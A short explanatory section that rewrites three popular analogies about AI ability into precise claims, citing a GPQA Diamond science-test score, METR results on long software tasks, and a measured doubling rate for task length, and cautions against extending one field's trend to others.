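### Three analogies rewritten

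Readers can check a comparison only if it specifies the tasks, the people, the success rate and the date. Three common analogies look quite different once these details are added.

A more precise version of the claim that "AI has reached PhD level" is that the best model in August 2026 scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where two groups of experts scored 81.2% and 69.7%. This result is still impressive, but it doesn't show whether the model can plan an experiment.

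**"AI can do a day's work."** In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 self-contained software tasks at least some of the time, and four reliably. METR estimates that each task would take a skilled person who was new to the project more than eight hours. An employer can use these results to decide how much checking to budget for.

A trend in one domain can't support a general forecast such as "AI was a school pupil last year and is a graduate this year, so next year it will be an expert." On METR's software tasks, the length of task that the best models complete half the time doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to January 2026, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. If that rate continues, this length will be between 5 and 11 times as great in a year. The forecast covers only software tasks of the kind METR uses, and a forecast for nursing or driving would need a growth rate measured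 in that field.
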